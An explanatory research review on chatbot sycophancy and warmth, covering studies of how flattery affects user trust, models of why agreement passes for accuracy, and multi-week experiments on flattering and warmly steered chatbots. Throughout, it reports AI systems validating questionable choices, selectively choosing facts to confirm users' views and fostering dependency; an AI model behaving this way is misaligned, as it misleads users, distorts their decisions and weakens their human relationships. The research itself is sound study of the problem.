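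People who found the chatbot more obsequious tended to trust it less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two samples. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and one of −0.34 means that the two ratings share about 12% of their variation.) They also tended to think less of the chatbot's information and to want to use it less. Excitement, meaning enthusiasm about the conversation, was associated with higher trust, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.25.

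Uncritical agreement, where a chatbot supports the user's view and questions none of their assumptions, had correlations with trust close to zero (−0.01 and 0.02). Readers distrusted a chatbot that fawned, but on average their trust was no lower when it agreed uncritically. This is the most uncomfortable result because uncritical agreement is the kind of sycophancy most likely to leave someone with bad advice.

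Correlations can't show which came first, the distrust or the impression of flattery. A reader who already distrusts a chatbot may see its compliments as ingratiating, while a reader who likes it may see ordinary friendliness. Rehani and colleagues also suspect that people notice flattery less when they are the ones being flattered, because agreement looks appropriate to someone who thinks they are right. They cite marketing research in which flattery made a good impression even when it was clearly insincere.

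Some users who notice flattery object to it, but others welcome it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines user discussions of ChatGPT's flattery. About 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust, and one user complained, "I can't trust its evaluation." Other users liked the flattery, and some compared it to established methods of psychotherapy. People who discuss a chatbot's personality are not typical users, so the percentage is a poor guide to users in general.

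### Everyday preferences are weaker

Experiments use chatbots designed to contrast with each other, but in the preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues reanalysed, people mostly chose between answers that nobody had designed to flatter or criticise. They only weakly preferred the more validating answer, and the user often deserved the agreement.

The preference looks so weak partly because people often compared equally agreeable answers, which gave them little chance to show a taste for flattery. The two answers were equally agreeable in 40% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, where people chose among four answers, they picked one that was more agreeable than all the others only 5.3% of the time.

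Agreement was most clearly justified when users made valid factual claims. In those cases, raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by about 14 percentage points, well above the average gap in either dataset. A rater who rewards a chatbot for confirming a true statement is rewarding accuracy. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, raters in Community Alignment favoured the less validating answer by 7.7 points.

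The importance of the user's claim had no consistent effect either. The gap grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes in Chatbot Arena, but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the raters' different roles, as website visitors or crowdworkers, may matter, but the datasets also contain different conversations, so the difference can't be attributed to role alone.

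This evidence counts against the broader claim that people prefer whichever answer flatters them more. It doesn't overturn the experiments on personal conflicts, since Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured validation of invalid moral claims.

### Choosing a fair comparison

The right comparison depends on the research question. To predict whether a planned change will please customers, researchers should compare the flattering version with the current product. To find out whether people like validation at all, they should compare it with a neutral chatbot. An unmodified chatbot isn't neutral enough, so Ibrahim and colleagues had to edit validating language out of an ordinary model's answers. A majority of their participants still chose the flattering chatbot. Comparing the flattering version with a chatbot that challenges users measures what a company would lose by being candid, provided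 the challenge is no harsher than a real product's would be.

Where the budget allows, all of these conditions belong in the same experiment, on the same underlying model. Naveed and Fain would have reached a much simpler conclusion with any two of their four personas. Flattery would have appeared to raise satisfaction by half a point if they had compared the strong flatterer only with the objective persona, and to have no effect if they had compared it only with the default.

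Studies should test at least three levels of flattery, because two can't show whether ratings peak in the middle. Kirk and colleagues similarly varied relationship-seeking by degrees. Researchers should also measure how much each version flatters users in actual conversations, because its instructions don't reliably predict this. Naveed and Fain's mild and strong flatterers had very different instructions, yet both validated users 94% of the time and differed mainly in how readily they backed down or accepted a user's assumptions.

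Warmth and length should be equal across the versions of the chatbot unless the researcher means to study them. Conlon and Schwardmann came close to this by changing only one sentence in the instructions. Matching them is harder with a critical chatbot, because models tend to become terse or formal when told to avoid praise. Sun and Wang's neutral chatbot was also more formal than their complimentary one, so informality may explain some of the apparent effect of compliments. Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can count the words in each version's replies and ask independent readers to rate their warmth.

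Asking participants what they noticed is also useful. In Sun and Wang's main experiment, people rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 on traits such as being complimentary and friendly, and the neutral one 4.81. That gap of 0.16 points compares with 0.7 in a pretest. If participants barely noticed the compliments, a small effect on trust is weak evidence of how people respond to praise they do notice.

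Yu and Rau's question about whether the chatbot would have agreed "even if my actions were clearly in the wrong" is particularly good for this purpose because it separates users who think they earned the agreement from users who think anyone would have got it. But participants answered such questions after every response they read, alongside the trust ratings, which may have made them more suspicious of the next response and exaggerated the fall in trust. Collecting all the ratings before asking about flattery is safer.

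## What users would have to learn for trust to correct itself

The hope that people will eventually turn away from flattering chatbots rests on a familiar idea about markets. A mechanic can charm a customer once, but if the car breaks down again the customer goes elsewhere. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear should lose them in the same way when its advice goes wrong. For that to happen, four conditions have to hold:

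- The error becomes visible, so the user finds out that the advice was bad.
- The user blames the chatbot, and not bad luck, other people or themselves.
- The user expects the error to recur.
- A better option is at hand, and the user can tell that it is better.

Even if each condition held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about a quarter of cases. Flattery also makes some of them less likely, starting with the user's first impression of how good the chatbot is.

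### Why agreement looks like accuracy

Even users who aren't vain can have reason to trust a chatbot that agrees with them. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) makes this argument about newspapers. Readers who can't directly check a newspaper's reports judge it by how plausible the reports sound. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor sources. Inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones do, so readers who are fairly sure they know the truth will expect inaccurate sources to contradict them more often too.

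An illustrative example shows how strong this effect can be. A user is 80% sure of a claim and gives even odds that a chatbot is good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right half the time). A good chatbot will agree if both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree | good) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A good chatbot will agree with the user 74% of the time, and a poor one half the time. If the user starts with even odds that the chatbot is good, the probability that it is good after it agrees is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. If it disagrees, the probability is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%.

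Now suppose the user learns that the claim was false. A good chatbot would have agreed with it only 10% of the time, so if the chatbot agreed, the probability that it is good is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If it disagreed, the probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%.

| Probability that the chatbot is good | It agreed | It disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the user learns the truth | 60% | 34% |
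| The user turns out to be wrong | 17% | 64% |
| The user turns out to be right | 64% | 17% |

The last row is easy to overlook. A chatbot that always agrees is exactly as accurate as its user. If the user is right 80% of the time, so is the chatbot, which is closer to a good chatbot's 90% than a poor one's 50%. A user who considered only those two possibilities would become more and more convinced that the chatbot was good, even if they checked every answer. To see the problem, they would have to notice that the chatbot is wrong exactly when they are.

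### How feedback changes the incentive to slant

Gentzkow and Shapiro then model how a news firm would behave if it knew that readers judged it this way. A high-quality firm always knows the truth and reports it. An ordinary firm has imperfect evidence and wants readers to think it is high-quality. If readers never learn the truth, the ordinary firm has to agree with them as often as they would expect a high-quality firm to.

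With readers who are 80% sure and evidence that is right 90% of the time, honest reporting would support the readers' view 74% of the time by their reckoning, but they would expect 80% from a perfect source. The firm closes the gap by misreporting some of the evidence that contradicts its readers. The share it misreports is

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π],

where θ is the readers' confidence and π is the accuracy of the evidence. Here the share is 0.06 / 0.26, or about 23%. If readers were only 70% sure, it would be about 12%.

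Readers in this model want the truth and don't enjoy flattery, and firms want a good reputation. Firms still slant their reports, though honest reporting could leave everyone better off. So a preference for agreeable sources doesn't prove that people want to be flattered.

Feedback weakens the incentive because a slanted report can embarrass the firm later. The firm reports honestly once the probability that readers learn the truth passes a threshold. The table gives a rough idea of where such a threshold might lie for a chatbot, assuming that users take its answers to be honest. Agreeing with a user who is certainly wrong gains about 25 percentage points of trust if the user never finds out and loses about 48 if they do. Honesty therefore earns more trust on average only if users find out more than about 35% of the time. If they find out one time in twenty, flattery still earns about 22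 points more trust on average.

Gentzkow and Shapiro support their argument with cases where feedback is quick. When weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Sports editors at the *New York Times* had a strong incentive to please local fans, but their published picks from 1994 to 2000 showed no overall favouritism towards the two New York football teams. Coding is probably the closest equivalent for chatbots, since users find out within minutes if a program doesn't run. Marriage advice is closer to their examples of slow feedback, such as reporting on a foreign war.

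Gentzkow and Shapiro also find that competition reduces media slant when independent rivals expose each other's mistakes. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) relates how sycophantic language models' errors are to the conditions under which people evaluate them, and notes that in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, media companies pander most to audiences with few other sources.

In the model, a newspaper with equal numbers of readers on opposite sides reports honestly, because everyone reads the same story and a slant that pleases one half offends the other. Chatbots lack this restraint because they talk to each user privately, so a chatbot can tell both parties to a quarrel that they were right.

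### How many outcomes it takes

A single bad outcome proves little, because good chatbots make mistakes too. Evidence builds up slowly, as another illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 30% of the time, and a user wants to know whether its error rate is 30% or 10%. The user starts with even odds and wants to reach odds of 20 to 1 before deciding.

Each error the user discovers multiplies the odds in favour of the 30% figure by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. Each correct answer multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition: an error adds 1.099 and a correct answer subtracts 0.251. The average gain per outcome is

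0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251 ≈ 0.154.

To reach odds of 20 to 1, the user needs about ln 20 / 0.154 ≈ 20 outcomes on average. The true number is slightly higher because the last error usually pushes the odds past 20 to 1. If the user checks one conversation in twenty, 20 outcomes require about 400 conversations, or more than a year at one a day.

The number of outcomes a user needs to see depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong. Telling a 15% error rate from a 10% one would take about 245 outcomes, or some 4,900 conversations. Initial trust matters too, since a user who starts out thinking the odds are 9 to 1 that the chatbot is the better kind needs about 34 outcomes instead of 20.

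These figures are for a user who remembers every outcome, randomly picks which conversations to check, and uses a chatbot that stays the same. Companies often replace their models within a year, so many users would have to start again before they had learned much about the old version.

### Who checks the answers

One check in twenty is an assumption. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 29.9% of users said they regularly checked chatbot answers, 34.6% sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never. These answers may overstate how often people check, since people tend to overstate good habits and 89.5% of respondents considered checking fully or mostly their own responsibility. Still, someone who checked a third of their conversations would have 20 outcomes after about 60 conversations, while someone who never checked would have none.

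In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked the chatbot's answers, while others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the particular answer.

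The people with the most misplaced trust are the least likely to collect evidence against it, which makes their trust less likely to correct itself. Participants also accepted more wrong answers from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one. But the questions were trivia worth £0.10 each, and people may take more care over a medical or financial decision.

A chatbot's agreement probably discourages users from checking its answers. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people failed to check results that confirmed their beliefs. In the example with the 80% claim, the user expects the chatbot to be right 70% of the time on average, so its agreement raises their confidence in the claim to about 90%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes what happens when a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's theory. If the user treats them as an unbiased sample,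 each one adds confidence without adding information about whether the theory is true, so the user sees less and less reason to check.

Polished work may have a similar effect. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, in one week of January 2026. When Claude produced work such as a document or program, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. They may have tested the results outside the conversation, for instance by running the code, but Anthropic could not see such tests.

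### Noticing flattery without seeing outcomes

Users can learn much faster by testing for flattery directly than by waiting to see how a chatbot's advice turns out. If the chatbot endorses a plan and then endorses its opposite, it must be wrong at least once.

Some users already test chatbots for flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. One user gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others posed as a different person, reworded the same question, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. These posts show that users can run such tests, but they don't establish that many do.

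Even a perfect reasoner could miss moderate flattery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Each user starts undecided about a claim and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. The chatbot replies either with a randomly chosen fact or with whatever information, true or invented, best supports that opinion. The user knows the chatbot might flatter them but not how often.

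On average, the simulated users learned how much the chatbot flattered them, because its replies tracked their opinions. Yet when it flattered them in 10 to 50% of replies, they were more likely to become at least 99% sure of something false than users of an impartial chatbot. Above that range, this became less common because heavy flattery was easy to spot. A chatbot that told only the truth, but chose which truths to mention, was harder to detect and misled these wary users more often than one that also made things up.

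The simulation's settings are arbitrary, so its exact percentages mean little for real products, but it does show that blatant flattery can undermine itself while subtler flattery survives. Real people also have trouble acting on their suspicions. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and still sank deeper into false beliefs. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot's advice affected participants who named flattery as a drawback of AI tools about as much as it affected everyone else.

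### Whom users blame, and where they can go

A user who discovers that a chatbot's advice was bad still has to decide why. If the advice was flattering and concerned a quarrel, the user can easily blame the other person, whom the chatbot has already called unreasonable. Other users blame themselves. One Reddit user who had given up on a project felt foolish for having trusted ChatGPT's praise, and another argued that a chatbot becomes a yes-man when the user's own thinking is contradictory.

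For trust to correct itself, users have to learn that a particular chatbot's agreement means little. Blaming the chatbot for an error doesn't teach them this if they think the error was a one-off or that the next update will fix it. If they conclude only that "AI makes mistakes," they may trust every chatbot less, including a candid one, and the flattering chatbot keeps its advantage.

Some of the Reddit users switched, and one praised the rival chatbot Grok for calling an offensive joke rude. Others stayed and learned to skim past the compliments, or wrote instructions asking for criticism. About 8% of the discussions were about such instructions. Switching may not help much if the alternatives flatter too, and Conlon and Schwardmann found their ordinary chatbot about as sycophantic as the average of the other models they tested. Users would also find it hard to tell whether a new chatbot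 is better. With the error rates used above, establishing that a chatbot is wrong only 10% of the time takes about 26 outcomes, or more than 500 conversations if the user checks one in twenty.

For many people the realistic alternative is no advice at all, and advice from a chatbot that flatters can easily be better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot favoured the user's leaning, but it also mentioned enough points on the other side that the decisions of people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. A user could know that such a chatbot flatters and still have good reason to keep using it.

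### Where the reasoning fits personal advice badly

In their model, Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that there is a fact to discover. But a question like "Was I right to leave my friend off the guest list?" may never have an answer that anyone could look up.

If people never find out the truth, they fall back on their own judgement to assess a source. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show that this can lead people to trust the wrong sources when they wrongly assume that their own reasoning is unbiased. Suppose, for illustration, that someone's judgement has a correlation of only 0.2 with the truth. Even a perfect source would then correlate only 0.2 with that judgement. A worthless source that shares the person's slant might correlate 0.1 with it, and so would look half as accurate as the perfect one. In the model, this misplaced trust can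 last indefinitely, and seeing a wider range of sources doesn't necessarily correct it. A flattering chatbot is an extreme case because it takes its slant from the user.

Advice can also change the outcome that is supposed to test it. Suppose a user quarrels with a friend, and a chatbot tells the user not to apologise. If the friend then stops calling, the user may conclude that the friend never cared much and that the chatbot was right, even though the friend may have stopped calling because there was no apology. If the user had apologised and the friendship had recovered, they still wouldn't know what would have happened without the apology.

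Finally, some users may want comfort even when they know it makes the answers less accurate. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, tested this with more than 7,000 American voters. They offered people a newsletter of *Boston Herald* articles, after showing some of them that the newspaper had reported only the facts that suited one party. Biden voters who saw a story slanted to the left rated the newsletter about half a standard deviation less accurate, but their sign-ups fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. When the slant was to the right, their sign-ups fell by 8.6 points, from 18.1%. Trump voters showed the reverse pattern.

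People cared about accuracy, since slant in their favour never significantly raised demand. Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy and confirmation mattered about equally. The comparison with chatbots is limited, because signing up for a free newsletter is a small decision and political loyalty differs from wanting reassurance after a quarrel. But the experiment shows that people can recognise a source as less accurate and still want it almost as much as before.

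### What to expect from longer studies

If this reasoning is right, people who use a flattering chatbot for weeks without learning how its advice turned out should keep most of their performance trust, though they may enjoy the compliments less as they get used to them. A clear fall in performance trust would suggest that they had spotted the flattery from the pattern of replies.

Experiments that show users the outcome should have a much larger effect, at least when the user was wrong. Users should then trust the flattering chatbot less and one that disagreed more. The change will probably be smaller than in the worked example, because people can find other explanations for a bad result. Feedback that proves the user right should make the flatterer look better.

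Among people who come for comfort, intention to return should fall less than trust in the chatbot's performance. If both fell equally, that would be evidence that users had wanted good advice and had mistaken agreement for it.

In everyday products, users will probably correct their trust soonest in tasks such as coding, where errors show up during the conversation. They will probably keep rating flattering personal advice more highly as long as companies collect ratings before anyone knows how the advice turned out.

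## What weeks of repeated use do to approval

People who discussed personal problems with a flattering chatbot for three weeks kept rating it as more helpful than a neutral one and felt increasingly understood by it. By contrast, people found chatbots with a warm, companionable manner less and less engaging over four weeks, although they also grew sadder about parting from them.

These findings come from two large randomised experiments. The researchers did not tell participants in either experiment how the chatbot's advice had turned out, so the results mainly show how time and repetition alone affect approval.

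### Three weeks of personal advice

For their longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,400 US adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 1,364. They randomly assigned each person to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. They set up the three chatbots as in their choice experiment.

Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations, four a week, each 7 to 20 turns long. Each time, they picked a topic from a list of 16. The researchers had written the topics around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where a chatbot that simply approved could do some harm.

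After each conversation, participants rated how helpful it had been, how well the chatbot understood them, how they felt and how likely they were to act on the advice. The flattering chatbot scored higher than the other two chatbots on all four. Helpfulness is the rating closest to performance trust, and the flattering chatbot kept its lead there for all three weeks. Ratings of feeling understood rose slightly for both the flattering and the neutral chatbot, but faster for the flattering one. No other rating rose, and mood after the conversations stayed flat or slipped a little.

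"Helpful" is a broad word, though, and people may have counted comfort as help, as they may when they rate an answer's quality. The researchers also analysed the advice itself and found that the flattering chatbot's was more self-focused and less considerate of other people, but users evidently didn't mark it down for that.

### Turning to the chatbot instead of friends

Each week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). These figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so individual ratings varied far more than the two groups' averages differed.

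The difference in preference appeared early and lasted through the three weeks, but it didn't keep growing. This measure is the experiment's nearest equivalent to return intention.

Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that feeling understood accounts for 59% of the difference, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and better mood for 34%. These shares total more than 100% because they overlap and the researchers estimated each separately. Feeling more certain about one's view did not explain the difference. The estimates are only suggestive, since researchers can't randomly assign people to feel understood, but they fit the reasons people gave in the choice experiment.

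Users of the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (d = 0.20), though they spent no less time with other people (d = −0.03). Ibrahim and colleagues think the flattering chatbot changed how human company felt by comparison. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. That gap was only 0.13 points for users of the flattering chatbot.

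Another experiment with 592 people supports this explanation. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

Another possible explanation is that flattered users came away thinking worse of the people they had discussed. The researchers tested this with 1,099 people and found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more than one with a neutral chatbot did. Blame could still build up gradually over 12 conversations. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the finding about it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

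Feeling understood by another person tends to go along with wider benefits, including intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one may be wrong. Approval of the flattering chatbot stayed high for three weeks, but its users showed no gain in intellectual humility (d = 0.01) and felt no better understood by other people. They didn't become noticeably vainer either, since they rated themselves about as highly against the average person as users of the neutral chatbot did.

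The result on time spent with others compares one style of chatbot with another, so it doesn't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one. To test that, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person.

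Most of these users wanted AI for work and practical tasks, and some said that when they didn't have it, they asked friends or colleagues for help. So a chatbot may replace some human contact whether or not it flatters. Comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one would not reveal this effect, because both could have it.

### What three weeks gave users a chance to learn

In the three-week experiment, the researchers cleared the chatbot's history after each conversation, so it could not ask how last week's advice had gone or use what the person had told it before. People still felt increasingly understood.

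Some participants presumably acted on the advice, since users of the flattering chatbot were more inclined to, but they would have had to find out for themselves whether it was good. They could have learned little, assuming the error rates used earlier of 30% for a poor chatbot and 10% for a good one. Even a user who started with even odds and discovered the outcome of all 12 conversations would typically reach odds of about 6 to 1 that the chatbot was the poor one. A user with a one-in-twenty chance of checking each conversation would have a 54% chance (0.95 to the power of 12) of checking none.

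We should expect steady ratings under these conditions, so they are weak evidence that users would keep approving of a chatbot after it had let them down.

Participants had a chance to notice a pattern, which is fairly obvious when a chatbot supports someone in dropping a friend, skipping sleep and refusing to help. At the end of the study, they rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and their answers matched how the researchers had designed the chatbots. So users of the flattering chatbot could tell that it was validating them, and they had still found it more helpful.

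They may still have taken the validation as a fair judgement, as one man in Sun and Wang's experiment did.

Payment limits what we can learn about continued use from the experiment. Participants earned about $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions, and 84% of those with a chatbot completed them all. Dropout did not differ reliably between the groups, but the money gave participants a good reason to stay even if their chatbot bored them.

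Asking people about their habits afterwards can't replace observing what they do. Two weeks after the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for longer reported using it less than the others did, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use.

### Setting warmth by degrees

Kirk and colleagues ran their experiment a year earlier, between April and June 2025, and studied warmth rather than agreement. They wanted to vary the chatbot's warmth by precise amounts, which is hard to do with written instructions.

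A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, another list of numbers that pushes the activations towards a chosen kind of answer. They used almost 16,000 examples, each pairing an answer that sought a relationship with the user with one that avoided it. Then they added the vector v to the activations a at one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model:

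a′ = a + λv.

The experiment used five doses, written as λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. With a positive λ it jokes, expresses feelings, confides in the user and may claim to have had experiences of its own, while a negative λ makes it formal and impersonal.

Steering also prevents participants from undoing the treatment. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for example to act more like a tool. On a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. In a trial with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the strength of steering, and the answers remained coherent.

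Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up for the main experiment, 1,996 completed at least one conversation. They talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated UK policy. Independently of topic, half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100.

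Averaged over the month, the warm versions (positive doses) scored 7.4 points higher than the cold ones (negative doses) for being engaging and 5.4 points higher for being likeable. The difference in helpfulness was 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. People also felt slightly better after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank over the month, and their emotional and social health showed no detectable improvement.

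### Why the trend cannot be extended

The fall in the warm versions' engagement lead, from 11 points to 4, can be checked against the trends behind it. Kirk and colleagues report that ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. The gap therefore closed by 0.36 points a session. There are 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth:

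11 − 19 × 0.36 ≈ 4.2.

This agrees with the reported 4-point lead and 62% fall. The midpoint between 11 and 4.2 is 7.6, which is close to the average lead for the month.

The agreement between these numbers is weaker evidence than it seems because they all come from the same statistical model, which assumed that the gap changed in a straight line. They would agree just as well if the real gap had narrowed quickly in the first week and barely changed afterwards.

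If the straight line continued, the gap would close after about 12 more sessions, in the seventh week, and then reverse. After a year of weekday conversations, people would rate the cold versions 82 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. That is absurd, so the line has to bend at some point, but four weeks of data can't show where. The table compares three simple possibilities, all starting from an 11-point lead and falling to 4.2 points at session 20.

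| What happens to the warm versions' lead | Session 20 | Session 40 | Session 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling by 0.36 points a session | 4.2 | −3.0 | −10.2 |
| Keeps shrinking by 5% a session | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Stops falling after the first month | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

In the first case, users end up preferring the cold chatbot. In the second they become indifferent, and in the third they still prefer the warm one. The first two would have been hard to tell apart during the experiment, because they differ by less than a point at session 10 and even the month's average lead has a margin of error of about 2 points.

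The 11-point lead was over deliberately cold chatbots, which few people use by choice. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at a dose of 0.28. A very warm chatbot's lead over an ordinary product could start smaller, and it might fade faster or more slowly.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. A gambler may strongly want to play slot machines while enjoying them less every month.

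Kirk and colleagues measured liking through ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations with the AI were finished for the week. On a scale from 0 to 100, users of the warm versions scored 6.0 points higher than users of the cold ones. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and it rose faster the warmer the chatbot was. By a rough calculation from the reported coefficients, the gap grew from about 5 points in the first week to 7 in the fourth.

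Participants came to like the warm versions less, while this measure of wanting rose. Those who had used the warm versions were also 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. In the separate group who had talked to a chatbot only once, warmth had no detectable effect on that interest a month later.

Feeling sad on a Friday is an imperfect measure of wanting the chatbot's company. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot for good. People are often sad when something ends, even if they would not have chosen to continue it, so it is hard to separate that sadness from a growing desire for the chatbot.

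For that reason the researchers also observed a choice. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or leave at once. Participants earned a fixed amount, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Even so, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much higher separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 compared with 35.9).

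Goodbyes were most common among users of the moderately warm version. But users of the warm versions as a group were no more likely to say goodbye than users of the cold ones, because many users of the coldest chatbot said goodbye too. Some of these goodbyes were probably ordinary politeness. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high among people who had used a chatbot for a month as among those who had used one for a single session, which suggests that politeness doesn't fully explain the goodbyes. However, Kirk and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to these two groups.

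The researchers then looked at individual participants and sorted them by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less are the worrying group, and Kirk and colleagues say they show signals of dependency. That is a strong term, because the grouping uses only the direction of each trend. It includes someone whose enjoyment fell very slightly and whose sadness rose in the final week. The effect of warmth is also modest, with about one more person showing this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The difference was about one in 11 between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

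Users of the warm versions habituated slightly on average, but across all versions of the chatbot, 59% of participants liked theirs more as the month went on.

### The appeal of moderate warmth

Of the five doses of warmth, 0.5 scored highest for engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship. At the full dose of 1, the chatbot was less appealing and people became less attached to it. With only five doses, the true peak could lie some way to either side of 0.5.

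Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease that people may feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that talks about its childhood or gushes with emotion may also put people off. Garbled answers are unlikely to explain the drop, since answers lost little coherence in the trial with 297 people. Yu and Rau found much the same pattern when they varied flattery.

The typical 2025 model, at about 0.28, was below the peak, and models had been getting warmer from year to year. A company that made such a chatbot slightly warmer would probably have seen its ratings improve, and could easily have concluded that even more warmth would improve them further.

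### Why the two experiments differ

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Agreement with the user's views | Warmth and relationship-seeking |
| Main comparison | Flattering or neutral | Warm or cold |
| Conversations | 12 in three weeks | 20 in four weeks |
| Topics | Personal dilemmas | Personal topics or UK policy |
| Memory | None | For half the participants |
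| Helpfulness | Higher for the flattering chatbot throughout | Almost equal throughout |
| Mood after conversations | Better with the flattering chatbot | Better with warm versions, but the lead shrank |
| Feeling understood | Rose, faster with the flattering chatbot | Fell, faster with warm versions |

Relationship-seeking and flattery overlap. On standard tests of sycophancy, the steered model's average score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than participants experienced. Users of the warm versions therefore probably got more flattery. But they also got jokes, confidences and displays of feeling, any of which could have grown tiresome, and these may explain most of the fall from 11 points to 4.

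Ibrahim and colleagues kept the instructions on tone constant, so their experiment is the better guide to flattery. Approval remained higher for the flattering chatbot in that experiment.

The opposite trends in feeling understood conflict less than they appear to in the table, because in both experiments the more pleasing chatbot was still well ahead on this measure when the study ended. In the four-week experiment, feeling understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Their lead averaged 10.3 points and seems to have shrunk only from about 11.5 points to about 9.

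Any of several differences between the experiments could explain why the overall level rose in one and fell in the other, but neither team tested them. Kirk and colleagues asked once a week and combined feeling understood, feeling connected to the AI and believing that it was aware of one's thoughts in one measure. Half their participants were debating government policy, which gives a chatbot little chance to understand them. The models and the length of the conversations also differed.

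The chatbot's warmth made no difference to how helpful people rated it, but the topic did. People who discussed emotional matters rated their chatbot 4.3 points less helpful over the month than people who debated policy. Their ratings also fell by 0.28 points a session relative to the policy group's, or about 5 points over four weeks. They may have learned that daily talk about their problems wasn't solving them, or they may have run out of problems to discuss. Ibrahim and colleagues saw no such decline, but they asked for fewer conversations and offered different topics.

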